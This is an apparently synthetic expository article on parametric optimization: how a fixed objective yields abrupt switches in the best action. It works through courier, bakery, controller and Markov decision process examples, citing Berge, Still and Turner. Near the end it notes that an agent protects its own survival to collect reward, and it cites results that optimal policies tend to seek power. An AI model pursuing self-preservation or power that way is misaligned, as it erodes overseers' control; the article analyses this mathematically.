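# How a Fixed Objective Yields Abrupt Behavior Shifts as World Conditions Change

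## Why the best action can jump when the objective does not change

An agent has a fixed objective when it scores outcomes by one unchanging rule and always picks the action with the best score. Small changes in such an agent's surroundings often lead to small changes in what it does. But under some conditions two very different actions score equally well, and a slight change in those conditions can then switch the agent from one to the other. Parametric optimization is the branch of mathematics that studies this. *Lectures on Parametric Optimization* (Still, 2018) describes the field's main question as how the available options, the best choice and the best score change when a number in the problem changes slightly.

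A courier has to cross a river and wants only to minimize travel time. The bridge takes 30 minutes plus a traffic delay of d minutes, and the tunnel always takes 40. When the delay is 9.9 minutes, the bridge takes 39.9, so the courier uses it. When the delay is 10.1 minutes, the bridge would take 40.1, so the courier uses the tunnel. The route changes completely, but the travel time rises only from 39.9 minutes to 40.

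The courier's *objective*, the fixed rule for scoring outcomes, is "fewer minutes are better". *World conditions* are everything outside the objective that affects the best action, such as the traffic, the length of the tunnel, whether both crossings are open, and what the van can do. The delay d is a *parameter*, a number that stands for one world condition in a model. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. This courier faces only one situation, the fork before the river, so the policy gives only one action. If the courier faced forty forks a day, the policy would need an action for each, and one change in traffic could alter several of those actions at once.

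The *value function* gives the best score the agent can reach for each value of the parameter. For the courier it is

v(d) = min(30 + d, 40).

The *value gap* is the difference in score between the best action and the next best, which here is the distance between d and 10. The bridge is better by six minutes at d = 4, but the gap is zero at d = 10. This makes d = 10 an *indifference point*, a condition at which two actions score equally and a small change in either direction determines which is better. The shift from bridge to tunnel is a *switch*, an abrupt change in the best action or policy while the objective stays the same.

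On a graph, v rises by one minute per minute of delay up to d = 10 and is flat after that, so it has a kink but no jump. Milgrom and Segal (2002) showed in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that, for any set of options, wherever a value function has a slope, you can find it by holding the chosen action fixed and changing only the parameter. The slope of v is therefore 1 when the courier takes the bridge and 0 when the courier takes the tunnel, and someone who saw only the travel times could locate the switch from the kink.

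A courier who stays on the bridge at d = 10.1 loses six seconds, so the switch hardly matters to the courier, but it may matter a great deal to other people. If the bridge charges a toll, this courier's payments drop to zero at d = 10, and the van starts driving past the people who live beside the tunnel. The agent's own score has to change smoothly, but anything outside the objective can jump.

### The maximum theorem

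Claude Berge proved the general result behind this example in 1959. Write x for an action, θ for the parameter, C(θ) for the set of options available at θ, and f(x, θ) for the score of x at θ (for the courier, minus the travel time). The value function v and the set S of best actions are

v(θ) = max { f(x, θ) : x ∈ C(θ) }

S(θ) = { x ∈ C(θ) : f(x, θ) = v(θ) }.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the theorem in a form where, if f is continuous and C is continuous with nonempty compact values, then v is continuous and S is nonempty, compact-valued and upper hemicontinuous. The best score, v, therefore cannot jump. Upper hemicontinuity is weaker than continuity, so the best action can still switch abruptly within the limits it places on S, the set of best actions.

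The result fails if any of its conditions is dropped. One condition is that the score is continuous in the action and the parameter together. Suppose a drawbridge adds 15 minutes to every crossing that starts after noon. The bridge then takes 30 minutes just before noon and 45 just after, and the courier's best time jumps from 30 to 40.

The set of options has to be nonempty and compact. For choices described by finitely many numbers, compact means that the set is bounded and contains its own edges. An example from Still shows what can go wrong without compactness. The objective is to minimize x₂ − t·x₁, where x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers from zero upward. When t is zero or negative, the best score is 0. When t is positive, however small, a larger x₁ is always better, so no best choice exists.

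Finally, the options have to change continuously. Still splits this requirement into "no explosion", meaning that a tiny change in the parameter must not add options far from all the existing ones, and "no implosion", meaning that it must not remove an option without leaving a close substitute. Smooth formulas do not ensure this. For example, on the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, the constraint t·x₁ ≤ 0 has no effect at t = 0 but forbids half of the square at any other t. An agent that minimizes x₁ + x₂ reaches −2 if the remaining half contains the corner (−1, −1), and only −1 if it does not. The options change abruptly here because the parameter multiplies x₁. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) proves that options cannot vanish like this when the constraints are linear and the parameter only shifts their limits, as when a budget grows or shrinks, so long as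 some option always remains.

S is upper hemicontinuous at θ if, for every open set O that contains S(θ), O also contains S(θ′) for all θ′ close enough to θ. For the courier, S is {bridge} when d is below ten minutes, {bridge, tunnel} at exactly ten, and {tunnel} above. Upper hemicontinuity prevents a third route from becoming best when d is close to 10, but it allows the set to lose members, and the bridge drops out as soon as d passes 10. *Lower* hemicontinuity would forbid this loss, because it requires every best action at θ to have a best action near it at every nearby θ′. The theorem does not guarantee lower hemicontinuity for S. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a study of reward-trained language models, identifies this shrinking of the best set as a primary driver of policy instability.

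The reason is easiest to see when the options stay the same. If a small change in θ moves every option's score by at most some small amount ε, the highest score, v, also moves by at most ε, so v is continuous. Now suppose that x is the best action for a whole run of parameter values leading up to θ. Over that run, x scores at least as well as every rival. Because the scores are continuous, this is also true at θ, so x is still among the best actions there. But x may no longer be strictly better than every rival, since one can tie with it exactly at θ and score higher just beyond it.

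This also rules out a jump over any range of parameter values where the best action is always unique. The set S then always has one member, and Beker notes in *Theorem of the Maximum and Envelope Theorem* that a single-valued upper hemicontinuous map is a continuous function, so the best action changes gradually. The best action has to be unique *throughout* the range. The courier has a single best route at every delay except one, and that exception is enough to allow a jump.

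Curvature is the usual reason that the best action is unique. If the score is strictly concave (it bends downward everywhere) and any mixture of two options is itself an option, two different actions cannot tie for best, because the halfway point between them would beat both. The courier has no such halfway option, because only river lies between the bridge and the tunnel. Even when the optimum is unique, its path can have a sharp bend, for instance where it reaches a constraint and stops. To ensure that the path has a derivative, Still makes further assumptions about which constraints bind and how the score curves near the optimum.

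A continuous range of options does not by itself prevent jumps. In Beker's example, the agent picks any y from −1 to 1 to maximize x·y², where x is the parameter. The best choice is y = 0 when x is negative and either −1 or 1 when x is positive, and at x = 0 every choice ties. As x rises past zero, the best action therefore jumps from the middle of the range to one end. The best score is zero for negative x and x for positive x, so like the courier's best score, it has a kink at x = 0 but no jump.

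### Three causes of a switch

In the courier's case, the scores of two options cross, and on a full road network the same thing happens with many more routes. In *Parametric Shortest Paths in a Linearly Interpolated Graph*, Sriraman, Barton and colleagues (2026) let the travel time on every road change linearly from one value to another. Each route's total time then plots as a straight line too. The fastest time follows the lowest of these lines, and the best route changes at each corner. To find the corners, their algorithm takes the best route at each end of the range, computes where those two routes would take equal time, and searches for a faster route at that point. If there is none, that point is the only switch in the range. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats the procedure on each side of that point.

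If the courier can also use a ferry that takes 36 minutes plus a quarter of the delay d, the bridge is still best at d = 0 and the tunnel at d = 20. The bridge and tunnel still take equal time at d = 10, but the ferry is faster there, at 38.5 minutes against 40. So instead of switching from bridge to tunnel at d = 10, the courier switches from bridge to ferry at d = 8 and from ferry to tunnel at d = 16.

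Sriraman and colleagues also prove that a route that is fastest at both ends of the range is fastest everywhere in between. Checking the two ends is therefore enough to cover the whole range, provided that travel times change linearly. If they don't, a route can lose its lead and regain it. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) calls the set of parameter values for which a solution stays best its *critical region*. In the linear case, this region is a single interval. According to *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010), the fastest route in some networks of n junctions changes n^Ω(log n) times as one parameter varies, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. That is a worst case, and a real city map may have only a handful of changes.

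A switch can also happen because an option appears or disappears. Suppose the delay is four minutes and the bridge has a weight limit. If one more parcel puts the van over the limit, the courier must take the tunnel, and the travel time jumps from 34 minutes to 40. The value function cannot jump like this when two scores merely cross. Before a crossing, the value gap shrinks to zero, so anyone who can measure it can anticipate the switch. Here the gap stays at six minutes until the last parcel is added. The same thing happens in reverse when an option is added, including when the agent gains a new ability. A van that can ford the river has a route that comparing the bridge and the tunnel would not reveal.

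Treating a closed bridge as a bridge with an enormous delay makes the case resemble one where the values of two actions cross. This description is more useful when the delay passes through intermediate values, as it does when traffic builds up over an hour. When a barrier comes down, the delay skips those values, and it is more useful to describe the bridge as closed.

The remaining cause is that some choices come only in whole units. *Some envelope theorems for integer and discrete choice variables* (Sah and Zhao, 1990) lists the number of projects or children, yes-no decisions, and choices that carry a fixed cost. Suppose that a delivery firm's ideal number of vans is θ, and that its losses grow with the square of the distance from that ideal. If it could run fractions of a van, it would run exactly θ vans, and its fleet would change smoothly with demand. With whole vans, it switches from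 two to three at θ = 2.5. Two scores cross here as well, but the jump exists only because of the units. Finer units, such as vans hired by the half day, would make it smaller, whereas a more precise clock would not shrink the jump in the courier's case.

Like the firm, a language model chooses from a finite set of options, because it writes by picking one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Xu notes that the continuity conditions on actions hold automatically for any finite set, and attributes the instability of such policies to "the inherent discontinuity of optimization over a discrete action set".

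### A changed world and a changed objective

"Maximize profit" is a fixed objective, and yet the formula a firm maximizes changes every time a price does. If it earns 2 on a loaf and 3 on a cake, it maximizes 2 × loaves + 3 × cakes; when the margin on cakes rises to 4, the 3 becomes a 4. It is tempting to say that the objective has changed. A cleaner way to put it is to split the score in two:

f(x, θ) = u(o(x, θ)).

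Here o(x, θ) is the outcome that action x produces under conditions θ, and u is the rule that scores outcomes. For the firm, o is the money it ends up with and u is "more money is better". The price is part of o. The objective stays fixed as long as u does, even if the coefficients in f change. Beker accordingly treats prices as exogenous parameters, set outside the problem.

The maximum theorem applies to f whether the objective or the world has changed, so results about changed objectives can look like results about changed worlds. Xu's results, for example, concern changes in the reward, the score that training teaches a model to maximize. When a finite number of actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make any one of them the unique best action, and the policy jumps. The same mathematics applies to the courier. But Xu's results are evidence about what happens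 when designers adjust a reward, and the case where the world changes while the reward stays fixed needs separate evidence.

To an outside observer, a changed goal can look just like a switch. If the courier comes to enjoy the view from the bridge and counts it as worth half a minute, the indifference point moves to d = 10.5. At a delay of 10.2 minutes, the courier then goes back to the bridge, although the traffic is the same as yesterday. Restoring the old conditions can distinguish the two cases, because an agent with a fixed objective will then choose as it did before, ties aside. Those conditions include whatever the agent's earlier actions left behind, which is not always easy to restore.

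A *wrongly learned goal* is a separate problem, in which the agent's objective may be stable but was never the one its designers intended. An automated courier trained only on days when the delay was under ten minutes could learn either "arrive soon" or "use the bridge", since both fit those days equally well. If it learned the second, it will sit in traffic at d = 25, when its designers expected it to switch routes. A wrongly learned goal and an abrupt switch can also occur together, because an agent with the wrong objective still has indifference points, though not where its designers would look for them.

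Some responses look like jumps but are only steep. Suppose a courier takes the tunnel with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − 10)/0.1)), where d is the delay in minutes. Entropy regularization, which adds a bonus for randomness to the objective, produces rules of this kind. The probability is about 12 percent at a delay of 9.8 minutes and 88 percent at 10.2, so the change looks like a jump to anyone who records delays to the nearest minute. Finer measurements show that it is gradual. Between 9.99 and 10.01 minutes, the probability rises only from about 47.5 to 52.5 percent. The courier who strictly minimizes travel time goes from never using the tunnel to always using it over that same interval, and over any smaller interval around d = 10.

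## A production plan that jumps between corners as prices change

A bakery makes bread and cake. A batch of either takes one hour in the oven, which is free for four hours a day. A batch of bread takes one hour of labor and a batch of cake takes three, and the bakery has six hours of labor a day. Each batch of cake earns 2, and each batch of bread earns c, which moves with the market. If the bakery makes x batches of bread and y of cake, its problem is to

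maximize c·x + 2y

subject to x + y ≤ 4 (oven), x + 3y ≤ 6 (labor), x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

This is a *linear program*, a problem in which the score and the limits are all sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. We assume for now that the bakery can make fractions of a batch. Its objective is always to earn as much money as possible, and c is a world condition.

On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0). At least one of the best plans is always at a corner. From any plan that is not at a corner, you can move both ways along some straight line without leaving the area. Because the score is linear, it either rises in one of those directions or stays the same in both, so you can move one way until you reach another limit without lowering the score. Repeating this leads to a corner.

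So the bakery only has to compare four plans, which earn 0, 4, 3c + 2 and 4c. Making nothing is never best. The best plan is (0, 2) when c is below 2/3, (3, 1) when c is between 2/3 and 2, and (4, 0) when c is above 2. The value function is

v(c) = max(4, 3c + 2, 4c).

When bread earns 0.66 a batch, the bakery makes two batches of cake and no bread. When bread earns 0.67, it makes three batches of bread and one of cake, but its profit rises only from 4 to 4.01. The graph of v has no jumps, as the maximum theorem requires, but it has kinks at c = 2/3 and c = 2, where the plan changes. Its slope equals the number of batches of bread in the plan, which goes from 0 to 3 to 4 as c rises.

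Unlike the courier, the bakery has halfway options. It could make any mixture of (3, 1) and (4, 0), such as three and a half batches of bread and half a batch of cake. At c = 2, every such mixture earns exactly 8, the same as the two corners. At any other price, one of the two corners earns more than any mixture, so the bakery never has a reason to choose a mixture.

*Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) studies how the best plan changes in such problems, whereas earlier work mostly studied how the best score changes. It proves that the jumps disappear if the agent accepts any plan within some tolerance ε of the best score, however small, and then picks among those plans by a fixed linear rule. For example, if the bakery accepts any plan within 0.1 of the best profit and picks the one with the least bread,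 it makes 3 batches of bread at c = 2.1, 3.5 at c = 2.2 and 3.9 at c = 3.

Istace and colleagues argue that exact optimality often means little in practice, since data and software both contain small errors. That seems right for the bakery's profit, but it is less reassuring for the flour supplier, because a smaller tolerance makes the change steeper. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bakery goes from 3 batches to 3.5 as c rises from 2.01 to 2.02, and an agent that always chooses the exact best plan still jumps between corners.

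### Changing the resources instead

Now fix c at 1 and let the number of oven hours, b, vary. The best plan is

(0, b) when b is at most 2,

((3b − 6)/2, (6 − b)/2) when b is between 2 and 6,

(6, 0) when b is at least 6.

This plan moves along the edges of the area without jumping, and it changes direction only at b = 2 and b = 6. Up to b = 2, each extra oven hour adds a batch of cake. Between 2 and 6, labor is scarce too, so each extra hour adds one and a half batches of bread and removes half a batch of cake. Beyond 6, the bakery has no labor left to use more oven time.

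As the bakery's available oven time b increases, the marginal value of an oven hour, the extra profit from having one more, changes in jumps. It is 2 at first, falls to 1/2 at b = 2, and falls to 0 at b = 6. When the price of bread c changes instead, the plan jumps and the marginal value of an oven hour changes continuously. It is 0 up to c = 2/3, rises as (3c − 2)/2 up to c = 2, and equals c after that. Istace and colleagues prove that this reversal holds for linear programs in general. So a supplier who sells flour to the bakery should worry about sudden price changes, and someone who rents out oven time by the hour should worry about changes in how much oven time the bakery already has.

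A third kind of change affects the recipe, such as the labor that a batch of cake needs. Istace and colleagues find this the hardest case. The plan can jump even when the agent accepts near-best plans, because the changing parameter multiplies a quantity inside a constraint. In Still's example, such a constraint suddenly forbids half of a square.

The smooth response to resources depends on being able to make fractional amounts. Suppose the bakery must choose which of three whole crates to load into a van with a weight limit. Crate A weighs 10 and is worth 10, crate B weighs 6 and is worth 7, and crate C weighs 4 and is worth 2. With a capacity of 9, A is too heavy and B and C together weigh 10, so the best load is B alone, worth 7. With a capacity of 10, the best load is A, because it is worth 10 while B and C together are worth 9. One more unit of capacity therefore changes the entire load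 and raises its value from 7 to 10.

If the bakery could split the crates, it would carry B and three tenths of A at a capacity of 9, and B and four tenths of A at 10, with the value rising smoothly from 10 to 11. With whole crates, added capacity can remove B from the best load and later bring it back. B is in the best load from a capacity of 6 up to 10, is left out from 10 until 16, and returns at 16, where the van can carry both A and B.

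The value can jump because the set of possible loads changes, just as the courier's possible routes changed when the van became too heavy for the bridge.

### Finding every switch in advance

You can compare four corners by hand, but a factory with hundreds of products may have far too many for that. *Parametric programming* finds the switches without listing every corner. It starts from the best plan at one price, works out how far the price can move before that plan stops being best, and then moves to the next plan.

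To follow the steps, write s for idle oven hours and t for idle labor hours. The two limits become equations:

x + y + s = 4

x + 3y + t = 6.

The two equations have four variables, so setting two variables to zero determines the other two. Those two form a *basis*, and each basis that gives no negative quantities corresponds to a corner. At c = 1, the best corner is (3, 1), where s and t are zero and the *optimal basis* is {x, y}.

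Next, we find each zero variable's *reduced cost*, which is how much the bakery would lose per unit by raising it. If the bakery leaves one oven hour idle, it makes one and a half fewer batches of bread but half a batch more cake, so it loses 1.5c − 1. If it leaves one labor hour idle, it makes half a batch more bread but half a batch less cake, so it loses 1 − 0.5c.

The plan stays best as long as neither loss is negative. The first loss is nonnegative when c ≥ 2/3, and the second when c ≤ 2. The interval from 2/3 to 2 is both the *sensitivity range* of the price and the critical region of the plan (3, 1).

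At c = 2, leaving labor idle costs nothing, so t can enter the basis. As t rises, the bakery moves along the edge where the oven is full, making more bread and less cake, until y reaches zero at t = 2. Then y leaves the basis, and the new corner is (4, 0). The procedure computes the reduced costs for this basis, finds the range of c over which it stays optimal, and checks whether that range has another end to cross. It repeats this from the lower end of the original range, c = 2/3, and stops when the ranges cover every price of interest.

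| Basis | Best plan | Reduced costs | Critical region |
|---|---|---|---|
| {y, s} | (0, 2) | 2/3 − c for x; 2/3 for t | c ≤ 2/3 |
| {x, y} | (3, 1) | 1.5c − 1 for s; 1 − 0.5c for t | 2/3 ≤ c ≤ 2 |
| {x, t} | (4, 0) | c − 2 for y; c for s | c ≥ 2 |

The same calculation can test a new option. Jensen and Bard explain in *Sensitivity Analysis* that adding a variable leaves the optimum unchanged if its reduced cost is not negative. Suppose the bakery learns to make pastries, and a batch takes one oven hour and two labor hours. At c = 1, an hour of either resource is worth 1/2, so a batch of pastries uses resources worth 1.5. If pastries earn less than that, the plan stays at three batches of bread and one of cake. If they earn slightly more, the bakery switches to two batches of bread and two of pastries, and stops making cake. The test only works on options someone has already thought of, whether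 making pastries or fording the river.

Saaty and Gass (1954), in *Parametric Objective Function (Part 1)*, published this procedure for prices that depend on a single parameter. They showed that each best solution remains best over one interval of the parameter, and how to move from that interval to an adjoining one. Gass and Saaty (1955) outlined an extension to several parameters. *The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function*, which they published the same year, applied the idea to problems with two objectives, where the parameter is the relative weight on each. Varying that weight changes the objective rather than the world, but the arithmetic is the same. By 1964 the method was routine enough for an IBM manual, *An Introduction to Linear Programming*, to cover reduced costs, profit ranges and parametric programming.

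### Controllers that look up their next move

Parametric programming became useful for machines that must make decisions quickly. In *model predictive control*, a controller measures the state of a system, such as the temperatures and pressures in a chemical plant, and computes the best sequence of moves over the next several steps. It makes only the first move, then measures and computes again. *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations* (Bemporad, 2015) describes model predictive control as one of the most successful industrial techniques for controlling systems with several variables and limits. Its main drawback is that the controller must solve an optimization problem at every step.

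*Explicit* model predictive control solves that problem in advance for every state in some range. In 2000, *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* gave an algorithm for this. The parameter is the current state, and the result is a table of critical regions with a simple formula for each. When the controller runs, it only has to find the region that contains the current state and evaluate that region's formula.

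Consider a heating and cooling unit in a room that is x degrees above its target temperature. The unit can change the temperature by any amount u between −1 and 1, and it minimizes (x + u)² + u², which penalizes both the remaining error and the effort. Without the limits, the best choice would be u = −x/2. With them, the policy has three regions:

u = 1 when x ≤ −2,

u = −x/2 when −2 ≤ x ≤ 2,

u = −1 when x ≥ 2.

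Larger problems work the same way. You guess which limits will bind and treat them as equations. Solving these together with the condition for a minimum gives the best action as a linear function of the state plus a constant. This formula is correct wherever it satisfies all the other limits and relaxing any binding limit would not make the score worse. These conditions are linear inequalities in the state, and together they define the critical region.

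The policy changes slope at the edges of its regions but stays continuous. Bemporad states this as a general theorem for linear systems with a strictly convex quadratic cost, where the best plan is always unique. *The explicit solution of constrained LP-based receding horizon control* (Bemporad, 2000) also obtains a continuous policy for a controller based on linear programs. The state enters that problem through the limits, so it acts like the bakery's oven hours rather than the price of bread.

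The jumps return when the choices are on/off. If the heating and cooling unit can only choose −1, 0 or 1, it does nothing until the room is one degree too warm and then switches to full cooling. In *Real-Time Algorithms for Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Nurkanović, Pozharskiy and Diehl (2026) address this problem in systems whose physics has such switches, such as a robot hand that is either touching an object or not. The best policy in these systems is discontinuous, and the researchers show that standard methods can fail to find any workable move at the moment of a switch. Their algorithms approximate the policy with one that can also jump.

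How well a precomputed table works depends on how many regions it has. *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers* (Schaller, Arnström and colleagues, 2025) describes software that generates the table, and the code to use it, from a short description of the problem. A problem with m limits has 2^m combinations of limits that could bind, but most of them may never occur. The paper's controller for a house with solar panels and a battery had seven limits, but only 5 regions out of a possible 128. A model predictive controller with ten limits had 63 regions out of a possible 1,024, and looking up a move took about one microsecond, compared with 790 for a solver that started from scratch. A portfolio of seven stocks, however, had 127 regions out of a possible 128, one for every combination of stocks except holding none.

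### When the ranges are wrong or incomplete

Standard sensitivity ranges assume that only one number changes at a time. Suppose the margin on cake is d instead of 2. With d = 2, the plan (3, 1) is best for c between 2/3 and 2. With c = 1, it is best for d between 1 and 3. Now suppose the margin on bread rises to 1.8 and the margin on cake falls to 1.2. Both are within their ranges, but (3, 1) earns 6.6, while (4, 0) earns 7.2.

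The plan stays best as long as d/3 ≤ c ≤ d, which is a wedge on a graph of the two prices. The separate ranges for c and d are only slices through this wedge, each with the other price held fixed. Starting from c = 1 and d = 2, both prices can change at once, each by up to 20 percent in either direction, before the plan might stop being best.

*Decision making under uncertainty* (2000) questions the customary claim that a plan is fairly safe if it stays best over a large region. Even a correct region only shows where a plan is best for someone who knows the numbers. A manager who has to act before learning them may do better to keep some capacity free, though that may not be the best plan at any known price.

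Another problem is *degeneracy*, where more limits meet at a corner than are needed to define it. Suppose that packing takes two hours for a batch of bread and one for a batch of cake, and that the bakery has seven packing hours. The plan (3, 1) uses all of the oven time, labor and packing time. The plan (4, 0) would need eight packing hours, so it is no longer possible, and (3, 1) now stays best until c = 4. But the same corner has several bases. At c = 1, a program that describes the corner by the oven and labor limits will report that the range ends at 2. A program that uses the labor and packing limits will report 4, which is correct.

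A manager who sees the first report would expect a switch that doesn't happen. *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results* (2000) finds that the usual output does not answer managers' questions satisfactorily in such cases. Higle and Wallace (2003), in *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty in linear programming*, point out that most commercial packages include a sensitivity analysis in their standard report, so the problem matters in practice. A more complete analysis can avoid the error by looking at the corner itself instead of one basis. For quadratic problems, Arnström and Axehill (2024), in *A High-Performant Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programming Solver*, search for regions by adding or removing one binding limit at a time. They prove that this search reaches all the regions it needs even with degeneracy, and it ran about a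 hundred times faster than two established packages.

### Too many regions

The number of regions is a more fundamental limit. *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* recounts Murty's result that, even with one parameter, the number of times a linear program's best solution changes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. No method can list that many solutions quickly. According to Nemesch and colleagues, the interval-splitting method from the courier's road network needs between 2B − 1 and 3B − 2 optimizations to find B best solutions. That is at most seven for the bakery, but impractical when B is extremely large. Nemesch and colleagues note that some problems remain manageable as their costs change, such as finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points.

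Li, Liu and You (2026) show in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* that skipping the list and computing only how sharply the agent can react is also hard. They study the fastest rate at which the best action can change in problems like the heating unit's, where it never jumps. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of 22/21 of the right answer, or about 5 percent, even with a single parameter. The problem can be solved efficiently if either the number of variables or the number of limits is fixed.

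The proof by Li and colleagues uses a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Applying the function n times in a row produces a zigzag with 2^n straight pieces, each with a slope of 2^n up or down. They show how to turn a small neural network that computes this zigzag into a quadratic program whose best plan contains the network's output. With n = 8, part of the plan moves from 0 to 1 when the parameter moves by 1/256. In their experiments, a program built from such a network, with 16 variables, 32 limits and one parameter, had 266 regions. So a guarantee that the best action is continuous may be of very little use by itself, since a tiny change in conditions can still move the action from one extreme to the other.

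Much recent work aims to avoid computing unneeded regions. *manylp* (2026) is a solver for microbe simulations that solve a linear program for the cells' metabolism at every time step. It computes a region only when a simulation enters it, then reuses it across species, time steps and repeated runs. It also certifies whether each solution is unique, because a tie between solutions would leave the simulated cell's behavior undetermined. *Enhancing Interpretability of Stochastic Programming Solutions* (2026) uses regions to make a supply-chain plan easier to understand by grouping 100 scenarios into 6 operating modes. But it computes regions across the whole parameter space, and their number grows combinatorially with the number of uncertain parameters.

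Another approach replaces the table with a neural network. When there are many regions, even finding the one that contains the current state becomes slow, and *A Neural Network Framework for Discovering Closed-form Solutions to Quadratic Programs* (2025) proposes a network that gives the solution without that search. A network trained to tell regions apart may be a poor substitute where the exact boundaries matter. In *On Exact Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control Problems*, Lamakani and Pistikopoulos (2026) study controllers that act continuously instead of in steps, which makes some boundaries curved. Earlier work trained a classifier to approximate those boundaries, but Lamakani and Pistikopoulos compute them exactly and illustrate the method on an industrial evaporator with seven regions.

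You can also settle for plans that are nearly best. Nemesch and colleagues describe a method for problems with one parameter. It finds a set of plans that includes, for every parameter value, one that scores within a chosen percentage of the best. If you can efficiently find a near-best plan at any single value, the number of plans the method needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even when the number of exactly best plans grows exponentially. *An Adaptive Algorithm for the Approximation of General Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2026) handles several parameters and can produce either exact or approximate sets. *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* (2026) covers changes in resources.

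An approximate table works well for someone choosing a plan, who loses at most the chosen percentage, but it is less useful for predicting an agent that always picks the exact best plan. For the bakery, the plan (3, 1) is within 10 percent of the best profit at every c from about 0.54 to 3.3, so an approximate table could list only that plan for the whole interval, even though the bakery would switch plans twice.

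## A planning agent that switches when the future becomes less certain

The courier at the fork makes a single choice, and so does the bakery when it plans its day. Many agents instead make a series of choices, each of which affects what they can do next. The standard model of such an agent is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of *states*, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of *actions*. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The agent receives a *reward* at every step, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent maximizes the expected value of

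r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward t steps from now.

The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible from there on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected best score from the next state).

The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value, and the value gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values. When another action's Q-value exceeds that of the current best action, the agent switches to it.

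Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the task, or wait one step and receive 2. Then Q(take) = 1 and Q(wait) = 2γ, so the agent takes the 1 if γ is below 0.5 and waits if γ is above 0.5. The discount factor γ is part of the rule for scoring outcomes, so an agent whose γ falls from 0.6 to 0.4 has a new objective. Its change in behavior doesn't count as a switch in the sense used here, which requires the world to change while γ stays the same.

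### When the task may end early

Fix γ at 0.95, and suppose that after each step the task ends with probability h, in which case the agent gets nothing more. Waiting is now worth 0.95(1 − h)·2, so the agent waits only if

0.95(1 − h)·2 > 1.

The two options tie at h ≈ 0.474. At a risk of 47 percent, waiting is worth 1.007, so the agent waits. At 48 percent, waiting is worth 0.988, so the agent, with the same objective, takes the 1.

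This works because risk and impatience affect the score in the same way. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets the discount factor as the probability that the task continues for another step. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the discount factor by the probability of continuing, which here gives an *effective discount factor* of 0.95(1 − h). So someone who saw only the agent's choices could not tell whether the world had become riskier or the agent had become less patient.

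The more steps a plan takes, the smaller the increase in risk per step needed to make the agent abandon it. If the reward of 2 arrives after ten steps instead of one, the agent waits only if (0.95(1 − h))¹⁰·2 > 1, so it gives up when h, the risk per step, reaches about 1.8 percent.

So far the agent can't affect the risk. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* allows the probability of continuing to depend on the state and the action. Suppose our agent can give up 0.2 of its reward to halve the risk while it waits. Protected waiting is then worth 1.9(1 − h/2) − 0.2. As h rises, the agent now switches from unprotected to protected waiting at about 0.21, and gives up on the larger reward at about 0.74 instead of 0.47. Protected waiting comes between the other two options, much as the ferry came between the bridge and the tunnel. The agent protects itself because it has to survive to collect the 2,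 even though the objective has no term for survival.

### How often the best policy can change

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) writes the set of best policies as a function of the discount factor, γ. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner says that an *optimal policy shift* occurs at γ if the set just below γ differs from the set at γ. In the example, the set contains only "take" when γ is just below 0.5 and both actions when γ is 0.5.

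These results are about a changing objective, but they carry over to a changing world if the risk of ending is the same in every state and for every action, and if the agent receives no reward after the end. As that risk, h, rises from 0 to 1, the effective discount factor of an agent with γ = 0.95 falls continuously from 0.95 to 0. The agent won't show the shifts that occur between 0.95 and 1, because added risk never makes an agent more patient.

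In a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain result, Turner finds that a shift is possible exactly when some set of rewards would force the agent to trade a smaller reward now against a larger one later. His theorem states this in terms of the map alone. Suppose the agent at a fork can go next to A or B, and B leads directly to C but A does not. Some assignment of rewards makes the best action at the fork depend on γ exactly when the map contains three such places and one of these conditions also holds:

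- the agent cannot go directly from the fork to C, or
- A does not let the agent stay there and does not lead directly to B.

Whether the agent ever switches to B depends on the map. Suppose that the agent can go directly from the fork to C and can also stay at A. An impatient agent goes to A because A has a larger reward than B. The path through B can become best only if it is worth at least as much as staying at A forever. Since B's reward is smaller than A's, C and what follows must make up the difference. But then the agent would do better to go straight to C, so B never becomes the best choice.

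Turner remarks that most deterministic environments meet the criterion easily. The theorem only guarantees that *some* rewards produce a shift, though, so a given agent may never shift. For example, if only one state in a deterministic environment has a reward, the best policy is to get there as quickly as possible, whatever the discount factor. Turner shows that this no longer holds when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a shortcut has a 50% chance of reaching the goal in one step and otherwise never reaches it, while a safe route always takes two steps. An agent with a discount factor below 0.5 takes the shortcut, and a more patient one takes the safe route.

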